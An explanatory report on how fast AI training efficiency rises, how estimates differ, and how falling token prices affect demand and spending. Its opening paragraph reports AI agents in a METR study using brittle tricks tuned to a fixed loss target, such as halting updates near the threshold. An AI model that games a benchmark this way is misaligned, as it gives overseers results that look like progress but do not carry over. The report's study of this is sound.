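With a small, fixed target, any trick that reaches it counts as a gain, even if it isn't useful elsewhere. In METR's study, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target of 3.28, and Opus 4.8 prolonged training until the loss first reached the target. The contest's maintainer would reject both changes as brittle. The maintainer judged about 70 percent of the agents' ideas good enough to accept, but these accounted for only 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Many of the accepted ideas were changes to settings, which the maintainer considered less useful for other models.

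A public contest can also leak into the training data of the agents that enter it. When METR started agents from a record of November 2024, Opus 4.7 openly set out to apply later records it recalled. METR excluded those runs and found no such recall of records set after its March 2026 starting point. It could not determine whether OpenAI or Anthropic train their models on the contest itself.

Human contestants tune to the target too, but many of their gains carry over to larger models. The October 2024 version, scaled up to 1.5 billion weights, matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233. Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At the original size, the October 2024 code was between 3.4 and 3.8 times as fast as the starting version. Muon was also used to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, expects some other tricks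 to fail at scale, including a cap on the model's confidence in its predictions.

As training times shrink, fixed overheads such as loading data take up a larger share of the measured time, and saving a second on them does little for a training run that lasts months. Gundlach therefore recommends counting operations and training examples instead of seconds. The contest ends when the model can predict web text as well as a small GPT-2, so even these counts would miss efficiency gains in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

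## Frontier training from 2020 to 2026: how fast efficiency rises and why estimates differ

GPT-2 is a convenient target because it is small. Nobody runs a similar contest for current frontier models, because matching one with 2019 methods would take an enormous amount of computation. Researchers instead estimate how much of the rise in capability came from growth in training compute, and attribute the rest to better methods. Their estimates of the efficiency gain range from threefold to tenfold a year, compared with 1.6- to 1.7-fold for retraining GPT-2.

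### Efficiency as a remainder

This method needs a common capability score for models too different for any single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's result depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Under this assumption, a model scores 50 percent when the two are equal, and its score follows an S-shaped curve towards 0 or 100 percent as the gap widens. They then estimated the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with different units.

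When a developer trains several models with the same methods and data but different amounts of computation, their scores S tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute T:

$$S = k\,\ln T + b$$

The slope k measures how much compute helps, and b covers everything else. To turn b into a measure of efficiency, researchers use effective compute, which is training efficiency A multiplied by training compute. If efficiency triples while training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. The score then depends only on effective compute:

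$$S = k\,\ln(A\,T) + \text{constant}$$

If b rises by Δb in a year, efficiency has therefore grown by a factor of

$$e^{\Delta b/k}$$

Ho and colleagues estimated the slope, k, from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means efficiency rose about sixfold a year. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, so slightly more than half of the progress came from efficiency. The other 0.25 units imply that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of fivefold.

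The method's weakness is that b includes anything that raises scores without adding to T, such as better training data or data that happens to resemble the benchmarks. Models that reason at length before answering also score higher, but T leaves out the computing this reasoning uses. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, makes the small model look very efficient because T omits the computing used to train the larger one, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models.

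Errors in compute estimates also cause errors in b. If a company used half as much compute as analysts believe, its methods were twice as efficient as they appear.

An error in the slope can make efficiency appear to rise when it hasn't. Suppose the true k is 0.20, but an analyst uses 0.168. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods don't change, the analyst will find that b rises by about 0.05 a year and conclude that efficiency is growing by 36 percent a year. An error of this size is quite possible, since the slopes for the three Llama families were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. Those slopes imply efficiency gains of about 5-, 4- and 20-fold a year. With the statistical uncertainty in each family included, the range runs from no gain to 50-fold.

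### From threefold to tenfold a year

An earlier study by Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covered pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold over the period, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Cunningham and colleagues list two newer estimates that cover every stage of training. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) put the fall at 3.5-fold a year, and Ho (February 2026) put it at tenfold.

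The last column of the table shows how much of the growth in effective compute would come from efficiency if training compute grew fivefold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly efficiency gain | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 41 percent |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 44 percent |
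| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of frontier models up to 2025 | 6-fold | 53 percent |
| Ho, 2026 | All stages of training | 10-fold | 59 percent |

Raising the estimated efficiency gain from threefold to tenfold increases efficiency's share of progress only from about two fifths to three fifths, because on a logarithmic scale a tenfold gain is about twice a threefold one.

Some of the difference comes from timing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, when frontier progress in their units rose from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. Their test is not very reliable, because on average it detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. But the length of tasks that AI can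 complete, which METR measures separately, also began growing 40 percent faster in 2024.

A change of that size in capability greatly alters the remainder attributed to efficiency. With a k of 0.168, the earlier pace corresponds to an eightfold yearly rise in effective compute and the later pace to a 60-fold rise. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year before the break and 12-fold a year afterwards. These figures are too rough to use as estimates, but they show why a study that ends in 2023 and one from 2026 could disagree even if both were right.

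Reasoning models arrived in the autumn of 2024 and probably explain much of the pace of efficiency gains since then. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the shift to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Spread over two years, that would be a factor of 3.2 a year. The shift also made the models considerably more expensive to run, so part of the training efficiency gain in the newer estimates comes from developers moving computation from training to use. Developers cannot repeat the change in the same form, so the pace since 2024 is an unreliable basis for predicting future gains.

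### Scaling laws and Chinchilla

The estimates so far show how fast the remainder grew but not which discoveries produced it. To break it down, researchers rely on scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's loss falls as it gets larger and learns from more data. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the standard form:

$$L = L_0+\frac{u}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{v}{D^{\beta}}$$

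N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it learns from. L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants u, v, α and β come from experiments.

Each weight takes part in about six operations for each token, so training compute is roughly

$$T\approx 6ND$$

A developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more data. A large model that has seen little text wastes its capacity, while a small model soon stops benefiting from more text. At the best balance, the reducible loss (the part above L₀) falls as a power of compute:

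$$L-L_0\propto T^{-\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Gundlach and colleagues measured a κ of 0.093 for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. At that value, ten times as much compute lowers the reducible loss by 19 percent, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models and increasing the data more slowly. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. The rule is named after Chinchilla, the model they trained to demonstrate it. Under this rule, a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model 10 times larger and use 10 times as much data. Making the model 25 times larger would leave enough compute for only four times as much data.

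Later researchers traced the error mainly to the small size of the 2020 experiments and to details such as not counting some of the weights. The two rules give nearly the same efficiency at that scale and diverge only in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that by 2023 a developer who still followed the 2020 advice would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one who followed Chinchilla. Nobody knows how many developers had followed the older advice closely, so the industry's actual gain may have been smaller.

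### Which methods produced the gains

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments to find out what individual methods contributed. They removed or replaced one component of a model at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They tested components that most developers had adopted by 2023, including optimisers, ways of encoding word order, and normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a useful range. Most of these components saved less than half of the compute, and changing the learning rate schedule made almost no difference.

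The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from moving to transformers, gives an expected 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency for a modern small model over its predecessor of the early 2010s. When Gundlach and colleagues tested all the changes together, the improvement was 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested (better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token) brought the total to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study.

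Their explanation is that some methods save more compute the more a developer uses. The main example is the move from LSTMs to transformers, which researchers introduced in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, whereas a transformer can compare each token directly with many earlier ones.

A small difference in scaling exponents is enough to make the gain grow. Suppose the reducible loss falls as T to the power −0.075 with an old method and −0.1 with a new one. To match the new method at compute T, the old one needs an amount proportional to T to the power 0.1/0.075, or 4/3. The gain from switching is the ratio of the two amounts:

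$$\frac{T^{4/3}}{T}=T^{1/3}$$

With a thousand times as much compute, the new method's advantage is ten times as large. If the exponents were equal, the advantage would be the same at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes to measure the exponents. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. The researchers also compared a modern transformer with one from which they had removed four improvements made since 2017. The two had almost the same exponent, so the improvements saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

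The following breakdown comes from extending the fitted curves to about 10²² operations, a typical amount of training compute in 2023. Because the factors multiply, the shares are fractions of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72 percent |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7-fold | 16 percent |
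| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12 percent |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100 percent |

This total works out to 2.1-fold a year, somewhat below the threefold rate in the 2024 study. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. Better data could account for some of it, but the 2024 estimate may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument from Whitfill that the 2024 figure could overstate progress about tenfold, because the most efficient models also tended to use the most compute.

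The extrapolation is very long. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, less than a quarter as many as the smallest GPT-2, and the fitted curves start at about a millionth of the 2023 budget. Few researchers have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Transformers and Chinchilla still account for most of the measured gain if the difference in exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller, but the factor of 352 is only a rough estimate. The finding that the advantage of transformers grew with scale is more reliable, because it appears within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

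### If compute stopped growing

Efficiency gains are hard to separate from growth in compute when a method's advantage depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if every developer used the same mixture-of-experts transformer for several years while training budgets grew, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63 percent a year. It would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. The LSTM comparison would therefore suggest rapid progress in methods, even though the methods had not changed.

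If budgets stopped growing, the 63 percent would fall to zero. At a fixed budget of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods may have improved only about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.3-fold a year. Limits on energy, chips or investment could therefore slow growth in measured efficiency as well as in compute. In Ho and colleagues' more optimistic model, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed, slightly more than half the usual pace. But they assume that methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, and they acknowledge that they lacked the data to test this.

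A good reply to the pessimistic view is that developers were scaling up throughout this period, so they looked for methods that work well at large scale and had little reason to keep the others. If compute had stayed the same, they would have searched for improvements at that level and might have found many. If so, scale-dependent methods account for much of the past gains because researchers were looking for them, even though other improvements were available.

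The contest to retrain GPT-2 offers some support for this, because it sped up training more than 30-fold at a small scale, far more than the ablation experiments would suggest. However, many of the ideas came from researchers who may have been developing methods for larger models.

A lack of compute could also make good methods harder to discover. If a method helps only in large models, a developer who lacks the compute for large experiments may discard it. The error in the 2020 scaling law arose similarly, because the experiments were too small to reveal it.

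How often developers measure progress also affects how much the past record exaggerates progress at fixed compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. Someone who looks back over the whole period credits the method with the full factor of 4. A company that compares the method with its previous one at adoption, then makes the new method its baseline, counts only the gain at the scale used at the time.

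If training compute grows fivefold a year and the company makes this comparison every four months, compute grows 1.7-fold between comparisons. In Davidson's example, that raises the method's advantage by only about 6 percent. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress every few months and concludes that scale dependence inflates their figures only slightly. This may be true of internal figures, which the companies don't publish. The argument is weaker for public estimates such as the 22,000-fold gain, because they compare models across a decade.

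### How much is better data?

Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, and Patel and Han made a similar case for pretraining in September 2026. Better data would explain why researchers find it hard to identify the methods behind the remaining efficiency gains. Developers can filter out badly written pages, remove duplicates, have experts write new examples, or use existing models to generate more text. None of these changes alters a model's design, so an ablation study of its components would not measure their effect.

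Direct comparisons of public datasets suggest a more modest role, at least until 2023. In a 2024 study by Li and others, which Gundlach and colleagues discuss, most older collections of web text were within a factor of 3 of one another in training efficiency. A new, carefully filtered collection was reportedly ten times as efficient as older data. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 3 is 11 percent of the 22,000-fold gain and a factor of 10 is 23 percent, so most of the progress would have to come from something else.

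But these comparisons cover only public web text for pretraining. They leave out companies' secret data and the practice tasks companies create for reinforcement learning, both of which may have mattered more after 2023. Millidge's claim could therefore be right about recent models even if it is wrong about the previous decade.

Estimates also depend on how researchers measure capability. Loss depends on the test text, so a model trained on better-chosen data may improve little at predicting ordinary web pages but much more on mathematics or programming benchmarks. Data will therefore tend to account for more of the progress in estimates based on benchmark scores than in those based on loss, which may be another reason the Rosetta Stone study found faster progress than its predecessor.

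Getting more out of the same text is also different from using better text. Cunningham and colleagues note that the 2024 study attributed most progress to methods that work as if the developer had more data. If so, a shortage of good text need not hold models back, because researchers can keep finding ways to learn more from what they have. But if progress has come mostly from better text, further progress will depend on finding or making more of it.

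Improving the data also takes computation to filter text with an AI model or generate new examples, and money to pay expert writers. Neither expense counts towards the compute of the final training run, so some of the apparent gain in efficiency is extra spending in another part of the budget.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Most AI companies have kept the training compute of recent models secret, so Cunningham and colleagues describe estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain and ask companies for better figures. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, who had led the work on the 2020 scaling law and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and wrote that public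 estimates had typically been too high.

The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov revises an earlier estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. Nesov now thinks Anthropic used the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000, and 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Half as many chips, each working at half the speed, would have performed a quarter as many operations, about 7.5 × 10²⁵.

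A correction of this size would noticeably change an efficiency estimate. Suppose an analyst compares a 2023 model, whose compute is known, with a 2026 model that supposedly used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and finds that compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold. If the newer model really used a quarter as much, the whole factor of 4 moves from compute to efficiency. Over three years, this changes the yearly rates by a factor of about 1.6:

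| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training compute | 5-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Yearly growth in efficiency | 6-fold | 9.5-fold |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 30-fold | 30-fold |
| Efficiency's share of the growth | 53 percent | 66 percent |

Effective compute stays the same because the model's score is unchanged. The corrected share of overall progress that comes from algorithms is within the 60 to 80 percent range that the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* suggests. If analysts had also overestimated the 2023 model's training compute fourfold, the two errors would cancel and the original growth rates would still be correct.

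The disclosure therefore suggests that efficiency has risen faster in recent years, but it can't establish a new rate because it gives only an upper limit on compute for most models. Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The disclosure doesn't affect the 2024 study, which ended with models from 2023. The sixfold estimate from 2025 would change only if analysts had overestimated the compute of the older models in its data by a growing margin.

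Anthropic may not be typical either. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains models more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, part of the surprise reflects a difference between companies rather than a change over time. Distillation could also make Anthropic's training look more efficient than it is. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, and if Anthropic counts only the computation spent on Opus itself, its figures leave out the computation used to train Mythos.

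A company can need a lot of compute even if its final training run uses little. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research compute for final training runs in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments, including those to find out which methods are worth using. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

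Kaplan's article also includes a chart of how the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models has fallen over time, in response to a similar chart that OpenAI published in November. If both companies added the training compute behind each point, outside researchers could calculate pretraining efficiency without having to guess how much compute was used, although loss would still leave out any contribution from reinforcement learning.

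## The price of a token: does cheaper AI raise total spending?

Better chips and better methods also make finished models cheaper to run. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cost $37.50 per million tokens. Less than two years later, a model that matched its score on a test of general knowledge cost 18 cents per million tokens. AI companies' revenue shrinks if customers respond to such a fall in price by using only a little more AI, but it grows if they use much more, which leaves more money for chips and research.

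### The falling price of GPT-4's abilities

Suppliers charge separately for input tokens (the customer's request) and output tokens (the model's answer). Epoch AI combined the two prices, giving input three times the weight of output. For each of six benchmarks, it tracked over time the price of the cheapest model that matched a given score, then fitted a constant rate of decline to those prices. By early 2025, the price of matching GPT-4 had fallen much more on some benchmarks than on others.

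| Test | Cheapest model to match GPT-4 | Price per million tokens | Fall since March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | $0.18 | 210-fold |
| PhD-level science questions | Phi 4, December 2024 | $0.12 | 310-fold |
| Programming | Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | $0.10 | 375-fold |
| Side-by-side comparisons by users | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, October 2024 | $0.07 | 540-fold |

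Across all tests and score levels, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The decline was also uneven over time. On the science questions, the price of matching GPT-4's score fell from $37.50 to 13 cents in 14 months, then by only one more cent over the next seven months. The fitted rate for that test is 40-fold a year, but the first and last prices alone give about 27-fold.

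Demirer and colleagues estimated in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026 that the price of intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold. Their earlier working paper found a fall of that size over two years for GPT-4-class models, or about 32-fold a year, which is well within Epoch AI's range.

These figures probably overstate the saving for an ordinary customer. A small model that equals GPT-4 on one test may be worse at other work, especially if its maker trained it with that test in mind. Price per token also doesn't reflect how many tokens a model uses. Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they write far more tokens before they answer.

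*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) included reasoning models and measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. From April 2024 to late 2025, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. On the science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. To isolate technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models. Any company with enough chips can run these models because their weights are published, so competition keeps profit margins low. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. The rest came from cheaper chips and, for closed models, probably lower margins.

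### Why the average price stayed flat

The average price that customers pay has barely fallen despite these declines. Demirer and colleagues found that buyers on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025. The average for output tokens moved between $2 and $4 without a lasting fall.

One reason is that buyers moved to better models. On an intelligence index that combines several benchmarks, the median token came from a model that scored 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 at the end of the year. Makers of closed models, whose weights are secret, often launch a new version at the old version's price, as Anthropic did with Claude 4 Sonnet. A customer who always buys the latest Sonnet therefore gets a better model for the same price.

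The most capable models have become more expensive. Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and that the price of Google's flagship Gemini rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Cheaper models are falling in price, but slowly. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

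Many customers also don't choose the cheapest model that meets their needs. The thousandfold figure tracks the lowest price at each level of intelligence, but models with nearly the same score can differ in price by a factor of 100. Not everyone wants the best model, either. In late 2025, programmers used models with an average score of 0.51, while the models used for translation averaged 0.32 and cost 17 cents per million input tokens.

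A task may not get cheaper even when the price per token falls. If a token costs 90 percent less but a reasoning model uses 20 times as many, the task costs twice as much. Gundlach and colleagues found that when they did not hold the score fixed, the cost of running their benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

### Elasticity and the Jevons paradox

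The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1 percent. If it has a constant value e, the quantity Q and the revenue R depend on the price p as follows:

$$Q\propto p^{-e},\qquad R=pQ\propto p^{1-e}$$

At a price elasticity of 1.1, a 90 percent price cut multiplies use by 10 to the power 1.1, or about 12.6. Each token costs a tenth as much, so total spending rises by only 26 percent. The result varies widely with the elasticity.

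| Elasticity | Use | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | down 68 percent |
| 0.8 | × 6.3 | down 37 percent |
| 1.0 | × 10 | unchanged |
| 1.1 | × 12.6 | up 26 percent |
| 1.5 | × 32 | × 3.2 |

If use rises by e percent for each 1% fall in price, revenue changes by about e − 1 percent. Use can therefore grow enormously while revenue rises little, or even falls if e is below 1.

When the elasticity is above 1, spending rises as use becomes cheaper. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that coal consumption had soared after James Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for a task (Fortune, 2026). In AI, computing corresponds to coal. If a model needs 90 percent less computing per token and the price falls by the same percentage, an elasticity of 1.1 means that total computing also rises by 26 percent.

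A company's revenue can fall while its computing use rises if it cuts its price by a larger percentage than its computing per token. Suppose it needs 20 percent less computing per token but lowers the price by 80 percent, and the price elasticity of demand is only 0.5. Customers then use 2.2 times as many tokens, so revenue falls by 55 percent while total computing rises by 79 percent. A rise in chip demand after a price cut therefore doesn't prove that the elasticity is above 1.

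### Estimating the response to price

Demirer and colleagues got an elasticity of only 0.55 when they compared different models, but this is a poor way to estimate elasticity because better models both cost more and attract more users. Their better estimate uses day-to-day price changes among providers of the same open model, which removes differences in quality between models. This method doesn't work for closed models, because they cost nearly the same from every provider. For example, Amazon's cloud service applied OpenAI's July 2026 price cuts on the day OpenAI announced them, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026).

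The estimates rest on 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter. Comparing providers of the same model gave an elasticity of 1.08. Also controlling for lasting differences between providers and daily changes in each model's popularity gave 1.11. The 95 percent confidence interval, about 0.7 to 1.5, is much wider than the gap between these estimates and 1. Across that interval, the effect of a 90 percent price cut ranges from halving revenue to multiplying it by 3.5.

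The figure also overstates how much the whole market responds, because a provider that cuts its price takes customers from others. Suppose ten providers each sell 100 million tokens a day. One cuts its price by 10 percent and gains 11 million, of which 9 million come from its rivals. If all ten made the same cut, each would gain about 2 million. The elasticity is therefore about 1.1 for the single provider and 0.2 for the market. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically, so part of the measured response doesn't come from customers' decisions.

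Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run, and the evidence supports them. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of OpenRouter, also found that use responds only weakly to price. A 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, according to BestHub's summary, *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*. This result adds little, however, because it compares different models, the same flaw as in the estimate of 0.55.

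The long-run response to lower prices may be much larger than the short-run response, and estimates based on day-to-day price changes miss it. A company that already uses a model can send it more requests the day the price falls, but one that doesn't must first find a use, write the software and persuade its managers. Products that make sense only at the lower price may take years to appear.

The long-run response is also harder to measure, because models improve as they get cheaper. Fortune reports that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023 and that spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. These two figures can't be combined to calculate an elasticity, because they cover different periods and much of the new spending may be on tasks that earlier models could not do.

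### The GPT-5.6 discounts of 2026

The price cuts for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026 were much larger than the usual daily changes. At launch, Luna cost $1 per million input tokens, Terra $2.50 and Sol $5, according to OpenAI's announcement, which Willison quotes. OpenRouter halved the prices of Luna and Terra from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent and Terra's by 20 percent, which brought the combined discounts to 90 and 60 percent. Sol stayed at full price, so it shows roughly what might have happened without a discount.

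OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the discount period with average daily use in the weeks before it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its figures.

| Model | Combined discount | Daily tokens | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90 percent | × 13.8 | × 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60 percent | × 5.6 | × 2.2 | 1.9 |
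| Sol | none | × 1.1 | × 1.1 | |

Luna's result is very close to the earlier estimate, but it too describes demand for one product. All three models were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so Luna and Terra might have gained users anyway. Customers who bought directly from OpenAI did not get OpenRouter's half of the discount, so some of them probably moved their requests to OpenRouter.

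OpenRouter calculates that about three quarters of the gain in market share came from OpenAI's competitors. Because market shares always add up to 100 percent, competitors can lose share while use of their models grows, and here it did grow slightly. The calculation therefore doesn't show that three quarters of the new tokens replaced use of other models. Use of competitors' models might have grown more without the discounts, but market shares don't show whether it would have.

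When OpenRouter's discount ended, the prices of Luna and Terra doubled. Yet over the next six days, customers used the two models 38 percent more than they had during the discount. Only about a third of the customers who had tried the models were still using them, so those who stayed must have been unusually heavy users. Some may have tested the models while they were cheap and then started moving larger jobs to them. Six days is too short to be sure, but we would expect such a delay if usage responds more to price in the long run than in the short run.

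### DeepSeek R1 and the demand for chips

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that performed about as well as some leading closed ones. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts DeepSeek's running costs at roughly a tenth of the usual level. It argues that demand then surged because bulk document processing, real-time translation and continuous code generation had become affordable.

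Chip sales are one test of the opposite prediction, that AI companies would do the same work with fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that spending on accelerators rose by 63 percent in 2025, so demand clearly did not collapse. But spending had tripled in 2024, before R1's release, so there is no sign of a sudden acceleration either. Annual figures are only a rough test, because customers order chips months ahead and can buy only what factories produce.

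Growing chip sales also can't show how much of the demand came from lower prices, because R1 offered new abilities too. Suppose a token becomes 90 percent cheaper, a reasoning model needs five times as many tokens per task, and customers triple the number of tasks. The price of a task has halved and total spending has risen by 50 percent, which is the pattern a Jevons paradox would produce. But suppose customers would have bought 1.5 times as many tasks even at the old price, because the model could do more. Then the lower price only doubled the number of tasks, which exactly offset the halved price. The elasticity is exactly 1, and the whole increase in spending comes from the model's new abilities.

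Nobody has such a breakdown for R1. Demirer and colleagues' daily record of token use begins in the month of its release, leaving almost no earlier period for comparison. For later releases, they found that use of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a more capable model, replaced use of its predecessor almost one for one. Total use grew as people adopted Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but less capable than the best models. It also grew with xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model that at least one popular coding app offered free.

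In these cases, low prices seem to have brought in new use, while better quality mostly moved existing customers to a newer model. The comparisons cover only 20 days on either side of each release and have no control group. They also miss uses that develop slowly, where new abilities may matter most.

### Frequent switching, one model at a time

Customers who would not use much more AI if it were cheaper may still switch models readily. On OpenRouter, a model usually keeps first place for only a few months. In December 2025, the ten most popular models accounted for about 60 percent of tokens, and none of them had existed that February. Among companies, Anthropic's share reached 50 percent early in the year, Google's passed 40 percent by midyear, and xAI took a large share from both in late August.

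Developers can also use several models at once (multi-homing). Even within a single coding app, different users choose different models. The share of Microsoft Azure's business customers that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to almost 50 percent in mid-2025. But most of these firms sent more than 90 percent of their tokens to one model. Demirer and colleagues infer that firms were mostly experimenting with the others.

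The Azure figures are a weak measure of competition between AI companies. OpenAI made the only widely used models on Azure at the time, so a firm that used two models there usually got both from OpenAI. A firm that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude on Amazon's service would count as using a single model. Multi-homing between companies could be much more common than these figures show.

Concentration on one model is also compatible with the rapid turnover on OpenRouter, because a firm can send nearly all its requests to one model in March and to another in June. OpenRouter's customers can switch especially easily because they reach every model through the same interface. An AI company risks losing the revenue from a good model when a competitor releases a better one.

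### Why closed models keep most of the market

Customers are willing to switch models, but most have not moved to the cheapest ones. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models cost roughly six times as much as open ones, yet handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens from May to September 2025 and brought in about 96 percent of the revenue.

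The difference in quality, at least on benchmarks, was much smaller. Weighted by use, open models scored about 90 percent as high as closed ones on the PhD-level science questions. The average time an open model took to match the best closed model on that test fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

Other studies of OpenRouter give somewhat different shares for open models. Aubakirova and colleagues put them at about a third of tokens by late 2025, while Demirer and colleagues report that their share rose to 45 percent in August and fell to 25 percent by December. The studies may differ in how they count free requests and classify models. None of them covers companies that run open models on their own computers, and OpenRouter handles less than 1 percent of the market.

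Benchmarks may miss qualities that customers pay for, such as reliability on long tasks. Nagle and Yue also suggest switching costs, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models, though they can't tell these explanations apart. OpenRouter makes switching easy and attracts developers who like to experiment, so closed models may have an even larger share among customers who buy directly.

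Open models can still push prices down. TSE's *How should AI be priced?* (2026) describes an economic model that predicts customers with low-value tasks will move to open models while those with high-value tasks will stay with a closed company, which should therefore cut prices in the middle of its range. OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026 fit this prediction only partly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes the growing pressure from cheap Chinese open models, but the largest cut was for Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5.6 model, and the price of the mid-range Terra was cut much less.

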